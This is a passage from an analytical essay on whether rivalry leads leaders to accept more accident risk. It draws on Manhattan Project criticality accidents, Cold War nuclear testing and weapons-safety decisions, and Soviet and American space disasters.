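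On the evening of 21 August 1945, a week after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was working alone, stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium core. The counters showed that the last brick would make the core critical. As he pulled it away, it slipped from his hand and fell onto the pile. He knocked it off and took the pile apart, but he died 25 days later.

Nine months later, on 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin used the same core to show a colleague the technique. He lowered a hollow beryllium half-sphere over it with one hand and held a screwdriver under the rim with the other to keep a gap open. The screwdriver slipped, the shell closed and the core became critical. Slotin flipped the shell off at once, but he died nine days later. The seven other people in the room survived the immediate effects.

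Neither man was racing Germany or Japan. The laboratory was preparing for nuclear tests in the Pacific that summer, which put some time pressure on the work, and some Americans already saw the Soviet Union as a rival. But Slotin's demonstration for a colleague could have waited for a safer method. He had done the procedure many times without harm, which fits Vaughan's normalisation of deviance. He had also sat with Daghlian in hospital and knew that a slip could kill him, so he knowingly accepted part of the danger, though he may have underestimated how likely a slip was.

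After Slotin's death, Los Alamos stopped assembling critical cores by hand and used remotely operated machines instead. The change followed a second fatal accident, nine months after the last wartime enemy had surrendered. A defender of the first view could answer that hand assembly was a habit people had learned in the haste of the wartime race. That is plausible, but there were too few accidents to test it by comparing rates before and after the surrender. One accident happened while Germany was still an enemy, when Rotblat survived a large dose of radiation at Los Alamos, which Brown puts at 1.5 joules per kilogram to his head and upper body.

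### What each view can claim

Those who think a rival justifies more risk have good evidence that fear of Germany started the work and made it urgent. They can also explain why the work continued after Germany's collapse, since Japan was still fighting and Groves expected to compete with the Soviet Union. But if a new enemy can always replace a defeated one, Germany's collapse is not much of a test of their view. Their only direct evidence of a higher limit on catastrophe is Buck's number.

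The organisational view best explains the months after the surrender, when curiosity, careers, reputations and routine kept people at work, and a routine procedure killed Daghlian and Slotin. It explains the response to atmospheric ignition much less well, because the project handled that warning nearly as a well-run organisation should. Teller raised the alarm, Oppenheimer soon took it to his superior, and Bethe checked the physics before anyone had died.

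People who believe that shared danger restrains leaders can cite the same response, since the physicists investigated the risk despite their fear of a Nazi bomb. But this restraint required little sacrifice, because a few theorists could do the calculations while everyone else kept working, and there was no risk of ignition until someone detonated a bomb. The physicists would have faced a real test only if Bethe had found a 1 per cent chance of ignition while they still believed that Germany was ahead.

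Hitler also heard about the possibility. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg would not say for certain that a chain reaction could be kept under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the idea of turning the Earth into a glowing star. Nautilus attributes the decision to end the German project to the scientists' doubt that they could deliver a bomb in time to affect the war, rather than to fear of such a catastrophe.

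## Was the danger knowingly accepted? Nuclear weapons in the Cold War

The physicists of the Manhattan Project worried about a danger that turned out not to exist. Ten years later, the US government was testing atomic bombs in Nevada and knew that radioactive dust fell on nearby towns. The rival was now the Soviet Union, which had tested an atomic bomb in 1949. Officials sometimes recorded their discussions word for word, so we can check whether they were thinking about the Soviet Union when they accepted the danger.

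### Fallout in Nevada

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made American nuclear weapons, tested its largest bombs in the Pacific and its smaller ones in Nevada, where testing was quicker and cheaper. A bomb's fireball that touches the ground sucks up dirt, which becomes radioactive and falls downwind as fallout.

On 23 February 1955 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, read his colleagues a letter from Senator Clinton Anderson, who led the congressional committee that oversaw them. A weather scientist had told Anderson that conditions in Nevada met the safety rules on only about one day in 25. Anderson asked whether the site was still useful for anything except very small bombs. According to the transcript in *Meeting No. 1062* (1955), Strauss said that if the decision were his alone, he would ship the bombs for the two large tests in the current series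 to Eniwetok, a Pacific atoll, and set them off on a raft. He thought this could take 60 or 90 days, but that waiting for the right weather in Nevada might take as long.

The other two commissioners present disagreed. Willard Libby, a chemist, said that going to the Pacific would set the weapons programme back a lot. Thomas Murray doubted the move would be quick and feared a year without tests. "We must not let anything interfere with this series of tests," he said. Libby thought people had to learn to live with the facts of life, and that "part of the facts of life are fallout". Strauss replied that people found this all right "if you don't live next door to it", and the general manager, Kenneth Nichols, added "or live under it".

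They knew which towns lay in the path of the fallout. Strauss said that clouds drifting east passed over Pioche in Nevada and St. George in Utah, "which they apparently always plaster". A path to the south was safer, but so narrow that a ten-degree shift in the wind would cause trouble again.

The commissioners therefore accepted a risk to other people, but nobody in the recorded discussion mentioned the Soviet Union or estimated what it would gain from a delay of two or three months. Murray worried about losing a year of tests, and Strauss about an accident that would "set us back with the public". Part of the discussion was off the record, but in the rest the agency seems to have been protecting its schedule.

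Papers from the previous year, when the commission was deciding how to use the site, refer more clearly to the rival. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Use of the Nevada Proving Grounds* (1954) includes a letter from its medical and biological advisers. "Speed is essential to national survival," they wrote, so some risks "must be accepted", and the government should be frank with the public about them. They wanted at most ten shots a year, normally with no more than three large ones. A separate committee under the physicist Isidor Rabi wanted no cap, because it saw no other way to keep the American lead in atomic weapons. The commission's staff sided with Rabi's committee but kept other limits. For example, nobody could fire a 50-kiloton bomb from a 500-foot tower until a smaller shot from that height had confirmed the safety calculations.

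Fear of the Soviet Union had helped set the pace of testing in 1954, but by 1955 the commissioners could defend that pace without mentioning the Soviet Union. The organisation had come to treat a schedule adopted because of the rival as a reason in itself, which makes it hard to separate the view that a rival justifies more risk from the view that organisations cause it.

The testers still took precautions that delayed tests by days rather than months. Time reported that Alvin Graves, the scientist who advised on each shot, had approved 11 explosions in 50 days and ordered at least 50 postponements. Graves had been standing behind Louis Slotin during the fatal 1946 accident at Los Alamos and had a cataract from the radiation.

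The Atomic Energy Commission gave the public a milder account of the danger than its commissioners gave one another. In *Atomic Test Effects in the Nevada Test Site Region* (1955), a booklet for local residents, the test manager acknowledged that some of them had been "exposed to potential risk" and thanked them for accepting it without fuss. He said that free people no longer had an atomic monopoly and that the tests gained precious time. The booklet also told readers that fallout was not a serious hazard to any living thing outside the site, and that "your best action is not to be worried about fall-out".

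Strauss (1955), in *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions*, assured the country that the Nevada hazard had been "successfully confined to the controlled area of the Test Site", in the same month that he talked to his colleagues about St. George. In March, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 1065* (1955), he asked for a list of rumours about fallout so that the agency could rebut them. By April he was attacking "reckless and alarming" predictions. The Press' *Dangers from Tests* (1955) quotes him as saying that the American people had generally received less radiation from the current Nevada tests than they normally got from nature every few days. Readers could learn little from this national average about the dose in a town downwind.

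Strauss may have believed that the doses were harmless. He wrote that the highest dose in any community was less than a third of what the agency allowed its own workers in a year. But radioactive iodine from the tests also settled on pastures and reached children through milk. The medical advisers had asked for more research on iodine and food chains in 1954, while Strauss called the amounts insignificant. In 1997 the US National Cancer Institute estimated that iodine from the Nevada tests would cause between 11,000 and 212,000 thyroid cancers. The commissioners knowingly accepted a risk that they thought was small but was in fact much larger.

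### The bomb that was too big

The planners of the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954 did not recognise most of the danger. They expected the hydrogen bomb to explode at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific with a force of 6 megatons (millions of tons of TNT), but the force was 15 megatons, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The exact reason for the mistake is still secret. The usual explanation is that the designers expected one form of lithium in the bomb to stay inert, but it added to the explosion.

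The planners also misunderstood the fallout. After a 10-megaton test in 1952, scientists could account for only about 5 per cent of the debris, so they assumed the rest had stayed high in the atmosphere. For Bravo they expected dangerous fallout to come from a column about 15 miles wide, but it came from a cloud about 100 miles wide. Within hours it was falling on Rongelap, an inhabited atoll 110 miles away. The Americans evacuated 236 islanders and 28 of their own military personnel. Fallout also sickened the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died that September.

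The planners had added safety margins to their forecast, but they had also decided to try to avoid evacuating nearby atolls before the test. This was partly to save money and partly because the good outcome of the 1952 test had persuaded them that the danger was small and made such precautions look unnecessary. Some officials thought the future of the free world might depend on the result, so there was pressure to succeed. But haste did not determine the date. The bomb was ready by 27 February, when the winds were somewhat better, but the commander had orders not to fire it before 1 March.

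After Bravo, officials could no longer claim ignorance of the danger. They enlarged the danger zone around the site from 57,000 to 570,000 square miles and continued the series. When India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that Moscow could use a halt to cancel out the American advantage. *Experiment in Annihilation* (Laurents, 1954), an attack on the tests, records that Strauss told reporters there was good reason to believe the Soviets had started work on the hydrogen bomb substantially earlier than the Americans. Strauss was wrong, since Edward Teller and his colleagues had been discussing the weapon in 1942. The original mistake can be explained without the Soviet threat, but officials used that threat to justify continuing the tests once they understood the danger.

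### Two plants in a hurry

In the autumn of 1957, a British plant and a Soviet plant that made material for nuclear weapons had serious accidents within two weeks of each other.

Windscale, in north-west England, made plutonium in two air-cooled reactors. Neutrons left energy stored in the reactors' graphite, and operators had to release it from time to time by heating the graphite. In October 1957 they thought a release in one reactor was dying away and heated the reactor again. The fuel caught fire, and radioactive material escaped over the countryside.

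The operators knew about the stored energy and had released it several times before. They did not know how hot the pile was, because its thermometers were not in the hottest places. The *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*, based on interviews with 37 people over nine days, found the instruments inadequate for the task. The American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025) says the fire revealed the risks of this kind of reactor. The inquiry behind the 1957 report was not fully independent, because its chairman, Sir William Penney, led the design of Britain's nuclear weapons and needed what the piles produced.

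Countryfile's *Britain's Chernobyl* attributes the haste at Windscale to Cold War pressure, which sometimes put production targets ahead of safety. But Daxue Sun notes that British leaders also wanted a hydrogen bomb to influence the Americans, who had moved far ahead. The bomb needed tritium, a form of hydrogen, and the staff had to make it in reactors designed only for plutonium. Britain was also hurrying to test its bomb before an international ban could prevent it. Without the Soviet threat, Britain would probably not have built a hydrogen bomb, but the wish to influence Washington and the prospect of a ban explain much of the hurry.

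Windscale's builders took one precaution despite the rush. While the piles were under construction, the physicist John Cockcroft insisted on expensive filters at the top of their chimneys. People called the filters Cockcroft's Folly until the fire, when they trapped much of the radioactive dust.

At Mayak, a secret plutonium plant in the Urals, the cooling system on a tank of liquid radioactive waste failed and nobody repaired it. The waste heated up, dried out, and on 29 September 1957 exploded with the force of at least 70 tons of TNT. The authorities eventually moved more than 10,000 people out of the contaminated area. The staff knew that the waste needed cooling, but their faulty instruments did not show how hot it had become.

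An earlier decision at Mayak is a clearer case of accepted risk. Stalin's government had rushed to build the plant to end the American monopoly on the bomb. When the first reactor began to leak in early 1949, its managers could have shut it down for a long repair and lost precious fuel. Instead, they had workers pull the fuel out and sort it by hand, which exposed many of them to high doses of radiation. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, joined in the work. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August. By the time of the 1957 explosion, it had been a nuclear power for eight years, and fixing a cooling system would hardly have delayed its weapons. Neglect explains the explosion better than fear of the Americans does, even if rivalry with them was why the plant had developed so carelessly.

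### Always and never

A government wants its nuclear weapons to always explode when it gives the order and never at any other time. These aims conflict, because anything that stops a weapon from exploding by mistake might also stop it from exploding in a war. The more a government fears an attack, the more it cares that its weapons will explode when ordered.

American designers made this trade-off when they changed how bombs were assembled. With early bombs, the crew kept the nuclear core separate and inserted it in flight, so a crash on take-off could not cause a nuclear explosion. Later in the 1950s, designers began to seal the core inside the weapon. This made the weapon ready for immediate use, but a crash or fire could now set off the ordinary explosive around a live core.

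That explosive has to fire at several points at once to squeeze the core evenly and produce a full nuclear explosion. An accident will usually set it off at one point, which squeezes the core unevenly. A weapon is one-point safe if this causes practically no nuclear explosion. The American standard, which dates from 1968, requires that if the explosive goes off at the worst possible point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT is no more than one in a million.

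Commanders had some reason to worry that safety measures would make weapons less reliable. Early warheads for the Polaris submarine missile were not one-point safe, and a pause in testing from 1958 to 1961 made it hard to redesign them, so engineers filled the core with a wire that absorbed neutrons. A small motor was supposed to pull the wire out when the warhead armed itself. The wires became brittle with age and could break. By 1966 the designers thought three quarters of the warheads of one version would not work.

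### Bombers in the air

In the late 1950s the Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's bombers, feared that Soviet missiles would destroy them on the ground with about 15 minutes' warning. Its commander, General Thomas Power, wanted to keep some bombers in the air at all times, out of the missiles' reach. By the early 1960s about a dozen B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs were aloft around the clock, refuelling in flight.

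Everyone involved in flying nuclear-armed bombers knew that aircraft crash. In January 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One went through most of the steps that lead to an explosion. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The Air Force continued its airborne alert flights with nuclear weapons for another seven years after the crash.

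On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker above the Spanish village of Palomares, killing seven airmen. The ordinary explosive in two of its four bombs went off when they hit the ground and scattered plutonium over the area. A third bomb landed almost intact, and the US Navy spent nearly three months recovering the fourth from the sea. On 21 January 1968 another B-52 caught fire and crashed on the ice near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. The explosive in all four of its bombs detonated and spread plutonium across the ice. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion.

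Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had tried to end the flights in 1966. He argued that a new radar network would warn of an attack, that missiles could retaliate without the bombers, and that stopping would save money. The Strategic Air Command resisted, and the two sides compromised on four flights a day. Within days of the Thule crash, the bombers stopped carrying nuclear weapons on these flights.

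The Americans accepted less accident risk in those years even though the Soviet Union was adding hundreds of long-range missiles. This can still fit the view that a more dangerous rival makes leaders accept more risk, because the threshold also depends on q, how much the rival gains if the leaders hold back. By 1968 the United States had about 1,000 missiles in underground silos and hundreds more on submarines, so the Soviet Union gained very little if a few bombers stayed on the ground. If q fell from 5 percentage points to half a point, the threshold would fall tenfold, however much harm a Soviet victory would do. The crashes also made accidents look worse, since they had angered people in two allied countries, Spain and Denmark.

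The two-year delay is harder to explain this way, because the case for stopping was nearly as strong in 1966 as in 1968. The command that ran the flights defended them, and it took a second crash to overcome its resistance. The formula explains McNamara's reasoning well, but the organisational view better explains why he did not get his way sooner.

### Who should hold the key

In December 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and saw American nuclear weapons on allied aircraft, guarded by little more than a lone American sentry. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for nuclear weapons in Europe. Nobody could arm a locked weapon without a code from higher authority.

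Many officers disliked the locks because they worried that a lock might fail or that the code might not reach them during a war. Some also resented the suggestion that their government did not trust them. The Strategic Air Command did not put locks on its bombers' weapons until the 1970s, and for decades the Navy left them off its submarine missiles because messages might not reach a submarine. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Strategic Air Command set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denies ever using that code.

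These officers faced a real enemy, and a weapon they could not unlock would have been useless against it. But they were also defending their independence from civilians, and the argument about readiness served both purposes. Kennedy's government faced the same enemy but favoured the locks, because an unauthorised launch could start a war that neither side wanted. In December 1962 the Pentagon official John McNaughton described the locks in a public speech, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. The view that shared danger restrains frightened leaders fits the locks better than it fits the bomber flights.

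### When the threat receded

If fear of the Soviet Union had made the Americans accept more accident risk, we would expect them to have become more careful when the Cold War ended. The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991.

Some practices changed quickly. Sandia's engineers had been warning since the 1970s that fire could set off older weapons on bombers parked at the end of runways, ready for take-off. In June 1990 Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, took one such weapon, a short-range missile known as the SRAM, off the bombers on alert. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ended the bomber alert after more than thirty years and withdrew most of the short-range nuclear weapons that American forces had abroad and at sea.

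Both decisions had other reasons besides the fading threat. Cheney acted weeks after the directors of the weapons laboratories had told Congress about the SRAM and newspapers had reported its dangers. Bush acted a month after a failed coup in Moscow, when he feared that the Soviet Union might lose control of its own weapons and wanted its leaders to make matching cuts, which they announced within days.

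In December 1990 a panel of three physicists led by Sidney Drell reported to Congress on the safety of the American nuclear arsenal. Only about a quarter of the weapons contained insensitive explosive, which is very hard to set off by accident, and only about half had the modern electrical safety system. The panel was particularly concerned about the W88, a new warhead for the Trident II submarine missile. The Navy had chosen a more sensitive explosive for it because the safer kind was heavier and would have reduced the missile's range or the number of warheads it could carry. The warheads also surrounded a rocket motor whose fuel could detonate. Drell and his colleagues thought the end of the Cold War was a good time to reconsider how much performance to give up for safety.

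The government did not redesign the W88, and when it refurbished the warhead thirty years later, it again used the more sensitive explosive. Once the threat had receded, the Americans stopped risky activities that cost nothing to stop, but they did not pay to replace a risky design. Money and habit explain the decision to keep the design better than fear of Moscow, which in the 1990s was at its lowest in half a century.

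A weaker threat can also make people less careful. On 30 August 2007 an Air Force crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing that the warheads were real, and nobody noticed for about 36 hours. Investigators blamed a long decline in the Air Force's attention to its nuclear work, which suggests that its discipline in keeping the weapons safe had depended partly on having an enemy.

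### Good design or good luck

The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. Scott Sagan, who found that the arsenal's near misses fitted Perrow's theory of normal accidents, thinks luck played a large part in this. So does Eric Schlosser, who stresses in *Command and Control* (2013) that some weapons stayed in service for years after engineers had warned about them.

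Weapons designers can reply that the record is what good engineering should produce. The conventional explosive went off in a total of six bombs at Palomares and Thule, and each time one-point safety prevented a nuclear explosion. The switch at Goldsboro was also a safety device that worked, and designers fit several such devices because they expect some to fail.

The record cannot settle the argument. If each of the 32 accidents had carried a 9 per cent chance of a nuclear explosion, the chance of having none would still have been about 5 per cent. The accidents therefore make a very high risk unlikely, but we cannot use them to tell a risk of one in a hundred from the official limit of one in a million. The evidence is weaker still because some of the bombs had no core inside. Physics supports the designers well on one-point safety, which they could check in experiments. Sagan and Schlosser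 are more convincing about switches and wiring, which fire and impact can damage in ways that nobody has tested. The engineers at Sandia who spent years trying to replace the older systems evidently did not think the absence of a nuclear explosion proved those systems safe.

### The same choices again

Some of these trade-offs have returned with the competition between the United States, Russia and China. In 2023 a bipartisan commission on America's strategic posture, appointed by Congress, recommended preparing to put part of the future bomber fleet back on continuous alert, because the country would soon face two nuclear rivals of comparable strength. The bombers would wait on the ground, with safer weapons than the SRAM, so the risk would probably be much smaller than it was in the 1960s. But the argument is the same one General Power made, that a rival might destroy bombers that are not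 ready to take off.

Russia has revived the nuclear-powered cruise missile, an idea the Americans abandoned in 1964. Such a missile could fly almost without limit and approach from directions that American defences do not cover, but a crash could scatter radioactive material from its reactor. In August 2019 an explosion on the White Sea killed at least five Russian nuclear specialists, and American officials concluded that the specialists had been recovering one of these missiles from the seabed. Russia kept working on the weapon, and in October 2025 its generals announced that it had flown 14,000 kilometres.

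## Is it the rival or the deadline? Space programmes

Space programmes offer more chances to see how the same organisation behaves without a rival than nuclear programmes do, because the Cold War lasted for most of the nuclear programmes' history. NASA, the American space agency, lost three astronauts while it was racing the Soviet Union to the Moon, and fourteen more in 1986 and 2003, when nobody was racing it. The danger fell mainly on crews and ground staff, so these cases concern private risk and are little help in understanding how leaders treat disasters that would ruin both sides.

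### Anniversaries and extra seats

In 1960 the Soviet Union was developing the R-16, a long-range missile, in response to the American Atlas. Work was ahead of schedule for a first launch in July 1961, according to Smithsonian magazine, which drew on a history by the rocket designer Boris Chertok. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces, decided to launch by 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the revolution.

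On 23 October the fuelled missile began to leak. Nedelin's launch commission ordered repairs without draining it. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, Nedelin and the chief designer, Mikhail Yangel, ignored the rule that unneeded staff should leave and stayed at the pad with about 150 other people. The next evening a second-stage engine fired by mistake and ignited the fuel below it. Yangel survived because he had gone to a bunker to smoke. Nedelin was killed, and estimates of the total dead run from 92 to 165.

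The Soviet Union had a military reason to want the missile soon, but that reason did not require a launch by 7 November. It is an even weaker explanation for why so many people were standing around a fuelled missile, since sending them away would have taken almost no time.

Soviet leaders did not always time flights to anniversaries. In early 1961 Sergei Korolev, who led the crewed space programme, proposed launching the first cosmonaut around May Day. Nikita Khrushchev refused to tie the flight to a holiday, probably because he feared a public disaster. The launch commission also required two successful flights with dogs and a dummy before a crewed launch. Both succeeded, and Yuri Gagarin flew on 12 April. The Americans were also cautious that spring. The rocket designer Wernher von Braun insisted on another uncrewed test, which delayed the first American's flight.

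Voskhod 1, in October 1964, is a clearer case of risk taken because of a rival. The Americans were building the two-person Gemini and three-person Apollo spacecraft. The Soviet Union's new spacecraft, Soyuz, was too far behind, so engineers put three seats into Vostok, a capsule designed for one. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Voskhod*, they had to remove the ejection seat, which left the crew with no escape during the first 40 or 50 seconds of flight. The three men also flew without spacesuits, so even a small air leak would have killed them, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *The USSR launches world's first space crew*.

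The engineers knew about both dangers, but accounts differ on who pushed for the flight. The historian Asif Siddiqi, quoted in *Voskhod program*, writes that Khrushchev ordered Korolev to fit in three men. RussianSpaceWeb treats this as a legend, because Korolev had already asked his engineer Konstantin Feoktistov about adding seats. Feoktistov thought it couldn't be done safely. Korolev then promised to lobby for an engineer to join the crew if Feoktistov found a way. Work sped up, and Feoktistov got one of the three seats.

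The crew came home safely. Soviet crews kept returning to Earth without spacesuits until June 1971, when a valve opened during the descent of Soyuz 11 and three cosmonauts died. The Americans had already been to the Moon by then. The rivalry helps explain why the first crew went without suits, but habit and cramped cabins better explain why crews still did so seven years later.

### Two deadly rushes in 1967

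On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in an Apollo capsule when it caught fire. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen, in which many ordinary materials burn fiercely. The hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut. All three men died. NASA knew that pure oxygen was a fire hazard, but had used it in space for years without a fatal fire. It had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket had no fuel in it.

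In NASA's *Apollo 8* (2018), the historian Jennifer Ross-Nazzal describes a speech that the flight director Gene Kranz gave to his staff after the Apollo 1 fire. He told them that they had known they were moving too quickly and that nobody had stood up to stop it. Chris Kraft, who ran flight operations, instead blamed the fact that many people had come to Apollo from weapons programmes and were not used to having a human being inside the machine.

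Secrecy may also have mattered. A Soviet trainee, Valentin Bondarenko, had burned to death in an oxygen-rich test chamber in 1961, and the Soviet Union hid his death for 25 years. American engineers already knew of the hazard in principle, so the news might have changed nothing.

In March 1967 General Nikolai Kamanin, who was in charge of cosmonaut training, said on Warsaw Radio that the Apollo 1 astronauts had died because of unnecessary haste, and that the Soviets were not rushing. Six weeks later Vladimir Komarov took off in Soyuz 1 and was killed when it crashed on its return to Earth.

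All three uncrewed tests of Soyuz had failed. One craft was lost on its return, one exploded during launch and wrecked the pad, and one came down with a hole in its heat shield. The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, a history based on diaries and the mission's radio transcripts, finds that most of the engineers still recommended flying a crew. On 25 March Kamanin told senior officials that his side had "full confidence" in the flight. Three weeks later he wrote in his diary that he was not fully confident, though he saw no strong reason to object.

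The Space Review reports at least 101 anomalies, a figure from a meeting on 14 April about Soyuz 1 and the second craft due to dock with it. Some may have been trivial, and engineers may have fixed others before the launch. This figure is better documented than the often-repeated claim that inspectors had found 203 faults. Today I Found Out's *The Most Disastrous Space Mission Ever* calls those 203 faults potentially fatal and describes the chief designer, Vasily Mishin, as horrified by the order to fly, but according to The Space Review he probably did not oppose the flight.

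Once Komarov was in orbit, one of his two solar panels failed to open, and controllers cancelled the second launch. On the way down, his main parachute jammed in its container, the reserve parachute tangled, and he hit the ground at 144 kilometres an hour. The parachute system had passed at least four drop tests, and even opponents of the launch had not worried about it. The second craft probably had the same defect, so if the first had worked properly in orbit and the second had launched, its three cosmonauts might have died too. Soviet leaders had accepted the risk of flying an unproven spacecraft, but they did not recognise the fault that killed Komarov.

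The Space Review gives three underlying reasons for the disaster: pressure to end a two-year gap in Soviet crewed flights, the approach of May Day and the revolution's fiftieth anniversary, and a system that discouraged dissent. At least three senior people objected at various stages, but the majority overruled them. The Americans had flown ten Gemini missions during the gap, so the pressure to end it came at least partly from the rivalry. Mishin said in 1990 that officials had always hurried his engineers, but denied that deadlines had led them to make mistakes.

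The Soviets insisted on two clean test flights before their first crewed flight in 1961, when the two sides were close, but launched a crewed flight without one in 1967, when they were well behind. Some race models predict that a losing competitor will gamble in this way. But Korolev had died and Khrushchev had fallen from power in the meantime, so the change may have had more to do with who was in charge.

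### Why Apollo 8 went to the Moon early

In 1968 NASA was planning to use Apollo 8 for an Earth-orbit test of the lunar module, the craft that would land on the Moon. The module was late. On 7 August George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, asked Kraft whether Apollo 8 could go to the Moon without it. Nobody had flown in the redesigned Apollo capsule, and on the Saturn V rocket's last test it had shaken violently and three of its engines had failed.

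Apollo Explorer's *The Apollo Spacecraft* summarises Low's notes. At a meeting on 14 August the head of the astronauts, Deke Slayton, called the flight the only chance to reach the Moon before the end of 1969, the deadline President Kennedy had set. Robert Gilruth, who ran the Houston centre, thought it carried the least risk of any Apollo plan. The idea shocked NASA's administrator, James Webb. He let preparations begin but withheld approval until a crew had tested the capsule in Earth orbit on Apollo 7.

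*Artemis 2, Apollo 8, and the problem with history*, in The Space Review, quotes an October 1968 memo in which a senior CIA official called Apollo 8's likely flight "a result of the direct intelligence support" his analysts had given NASA. Frank Borman, who commanded Apollo 8, wrote twenty years later that Slayton had told him the CIA expected a Soviet flight around the Moon by the end of 1968.

The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 3)* finds Borman's account weak. Slayton's memoir describes the conversation without mentioning the Russians, and neither Low's diary nor NASA's official records of the decision mention Soviet plans. Intelligence was secret, but newspapers had covered the Soviet test flights, so Low could have written about those. In April, the CIA thought a Soviet crew was more likely to fly around the Moon in 1969 than in 1968. It may have learned more over the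 summer, but The Space Review also says the memo may have exaggerated the analysts' role, and the CIA had an obvious interest in claiming influence.

NASA's choice of route is further evidence that the schedule mattered most. A loop around the Moon would have been enough to beat the Soviet Union, and its path would have brought Apollo 8 home even if the main engine failed. The loop was therefore the better plan if the main aim was to get there first, but NASA chose lunar orbit, which the spacecraft could leave only if that engine worked. Kraft argued that an orbit was necessary to gain experience for the landing. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* records that an executive from one of the contractors still preferred the loop at the final review on 10 November.

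The deadline came from the rivalry, since Kennedy chose the Moon in 1961 as a race the United States could win. But The Space Review suggests that by 1963 he might have been ready to abandon the goal because of its cost, and that his murder turned Apollo into a memorial. By 1968, Soviet plans were only one of several reasons the deadline mattered to NASA.

The participants remembered very different odds. Borman told NASA that he had been 100 per cent sure of success. He recalled that his crewmate Bill Anders had thought success, a safe return without completing the mission, and death equally likely. That may be why Smithsonian magazine's *To Boldly Go* reports that the astronauts saw only a one-in-three chance of success. In Air & Space magazine's *How Apollo 8 ‘Saved 1968’*, Kraft tells Borman's wife, Susan, that her husband's chance of returning was fifty-fifty.

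In their records from 1968, the managers were much more optimistic. The engine that had to bring the crew home had failed in 4 of 3,200 test firings, or 1 in 800, and none of those failures involved the version Apollo 8 would use. One executive also pointed out that repeating Apollo 7 in Earth orbit would be a risk with no gain. The managers were therefore accepting more danger on one flight partly to avoid danger on others, and Gilruth could sincerely regard a bold mission as the cautious choice. Apollo 8 orbited the Moon on Christmas Eve and returned safely, but one success cannot show which of these odds was right.

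### Two shuttles without a race

By January 1986 the Soviet Union was still an adversary, but it was not racing the Americans to any goal in space. The space shuttle's main competitor was Ariane, a European rocket that was winning satellite customers from it.

On the night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, warned that cold weather would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters' joints. Hot gas had damaged seals on earlier flights, and some of the worst damage had followed the coldest launch, at 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 Celsius). The engineers advised NASA not to launch below that temperature. NASA managers disputed the evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. NASA launched the next morning, when the temperature was close to freezing. A seal failed, and all seven people on board died.

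The presidential commission under William Rogers found that nobody outside NASA had pressed for a launch that day. The pressure came from NASA's own plans. It had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985 and wanted to reach 24 a year by 1990, and the attempt was already putting a strain on training and the supply of spare parts. Richard Feynman, a commission member, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Two shuttles were eventually lost in 135 flights, or about 1 in every 68, so managers who believed their figure were taking a risk more than a thousand times as high as they thought.

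The Columbia accident had even less to do with a rival, because Russia was by then a partner in the International Space Station. During the launch in January 2003, a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. Foam had struck shuttles so often that managers treated it as a maintenance problem, which is a clear case of the normalisation of deviance. Engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request. The foam had made a hole in the wing, and the shuttle broke up as it returned on 1 February, killing all seven crew members.

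The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers were under pressure to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. The station had gone billions of dollars over budget, and the White House and Congress were watching to see whether NASA could keep to a schedule. NASA gave managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. In October 2002 foam dented part of a booster. Halting flights would have endangered the deadline, and managers kept flying while they studied the problem.

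The Challenger and Columbia accidents are strong evidence that deadline pressure can raise accident risk without a rival, but they do not show that it raises risk as much as a rival does. NASA flew 21 crewed missions up to and including the first Moon landing, and nobody died in flight. If each mission had been as dangerous as an average shuttle flight, there would still have been a 73 per cent chance of no deaths, so we cannot tell from this record whether the Moon race or the shuttle era was safer.

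### What a rival adds to a date

A deadline raises the acceptance threshold in the same way as a rival does, by making it costly to wait. If missing a date does harm c, the simple threshold formula becomes:

p* = (qL + c) / D

Suppose an accident does 1,000 units of harm and missing a deadline does 20. Without a rival, leaders would accept up to a 2 per cent risk of an accident to meet the deadline. If missing it also raises a rival's chance of success by 30 percentage points, and the rival's success would do 100 units of harm, they would accept up to 5 per cent.

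Defenders of the view that a rival makes more risk worth taking can say that this understates their case, because a rival can also make the date matter more, which raises c. Congress would probably not have paid for a landing by 1970 if the Soviet Union had had no space programme, so defenders can fairly claim that the rivalry put the Apollo crews in danger in the first place. But that doesn't show whether the rival made managers less careful once they had the money and the date.

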